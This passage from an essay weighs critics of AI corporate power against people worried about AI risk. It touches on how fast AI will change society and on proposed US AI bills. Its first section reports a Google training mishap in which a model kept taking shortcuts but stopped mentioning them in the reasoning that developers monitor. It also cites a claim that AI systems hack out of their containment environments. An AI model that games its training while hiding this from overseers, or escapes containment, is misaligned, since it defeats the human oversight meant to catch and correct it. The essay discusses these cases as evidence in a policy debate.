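Ganascia's point about will bears more directly on AI risk, and a mishap at Google suggests that developers can lose control of a system that has no will. Developers check on a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent while unmentioned ones rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

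The model wrote about shortcuts less because the penalty fell on writing about them, which doesn't require malice or consciousness. Google was describing its own mistake, which makes the account more credible than a boast or a prophecy. A model that cheats on a task is still far from one that causes a catastrophe, and Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. But the mishap does support one step in the argument for AI risk, that developers can train a system to do one thing, get another, and miss the difference.

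Butterick made a similar distinction in 2024, when he called a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malignant machine. He calls the idea of a malignant machine the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. Butterick is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI training, so he is not an ally of the industry. Yet he finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of the environments meant to contain them, and says this is already happening.

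Google's mishap also resembles what Vion-Dury fears will happen to people. The nurse in the insurance example changes her working hours to suit a formula meant to measure careful driving, which improves her score without changing how she drives.

His thesis even adds to the case that advanced AI is dangerous. If algorithms come to assist and manage most aspects of life, switching off a faulty one becomes disruptive, and the people who depend on it may be the first to object. A hospital that relies on software to schedule operations can't simply go back to paper on the day the software fails. Voluntary servitude would therefore make a dangerous system harder to correct, even if no company had intended this.

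### The pace of change

AI can progress rapidly without transforming society at the same speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They criticized both utopians and pessimists for tending to treat it as a separate species.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. Many AI chief executives take that power seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect the pace of change to depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt.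 Long drug trials are one such bottleneck, because even a drug designed by a very capable AI has to go through them.

If they are right, people have some time to argue about who controls AI and who gains from it, which is good news for Vion-Dury's readers. But a bottleneck that slows the use of AI in a hospital may not slow a program that breaks into computer networks. Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss such risks. They want a broad set of defences, including alignment, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand damage and recover.

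### Laws both camps could support

Critics of corporate power and people who worry about AI risk share some concerns, despite their quarrels. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as minds that might replace ours, and they wrote that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions. Alombert, who places the letter among the industry's myths, worries about industrial disinformation and private companies that nobody can inspect.

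Both camps could support parts of three proposals before the US Congress, which the news site Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is weaker because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

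People who fear a catastrophe and people who fear the companies can vote for the same bill, even if they disagree about whether superintelligence is near. The first group would want outsiders to test a model before its release, and the second would want the companies to lose the right to decide alone.

They would soon disagree about what else to do. Rules for the most advanced models would probably do little for a borrower rejected by a simple scoring program. Approval rules might also protect the largest companies, which can most easily handle the paperwork. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) describe governments as increasingly in thrall to AI companies, and anyone who shares that view will doubt that a regulator would stay independent. Bender and Muldowney also call it untenable to acknowledge the harms of these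 systems and still make room for responsible use, whereas many people who work on AI risk want a version of the technology that is safe to use.

The quarrel is also party-political. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) accuses the left of mocking and ignoring AI, and so ceding the debate to the right. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks the left will come to regret this as a generational mistake. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, but the complaint has some force, because people who assume that AI doesn't work will have little to say about how to handle AI that does.

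The camps disagree most about ownership. Alombert blames the harms less on digital technology than on the near-monopolies that develop it, and she wants more projects like Wikipedia, where contributors check and correct each other's work. She also favors Tournesol, a non-commercial platform that recommends videos according to citizens' judgments of their public value rather than view counts. Such projects are attractive answers to the problem of power, but they wouldn't solve the problem of control, because a cooperative could misapply a training penalty just as Google did.

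Solving the problem of control also wouldn't settle who has power. People who worry about AI risk would consider it a triumph if an AI did exactly what its owner wanted. But if the owner were the car insurer, drivers would still have to choose between the tracker and the higher premium.
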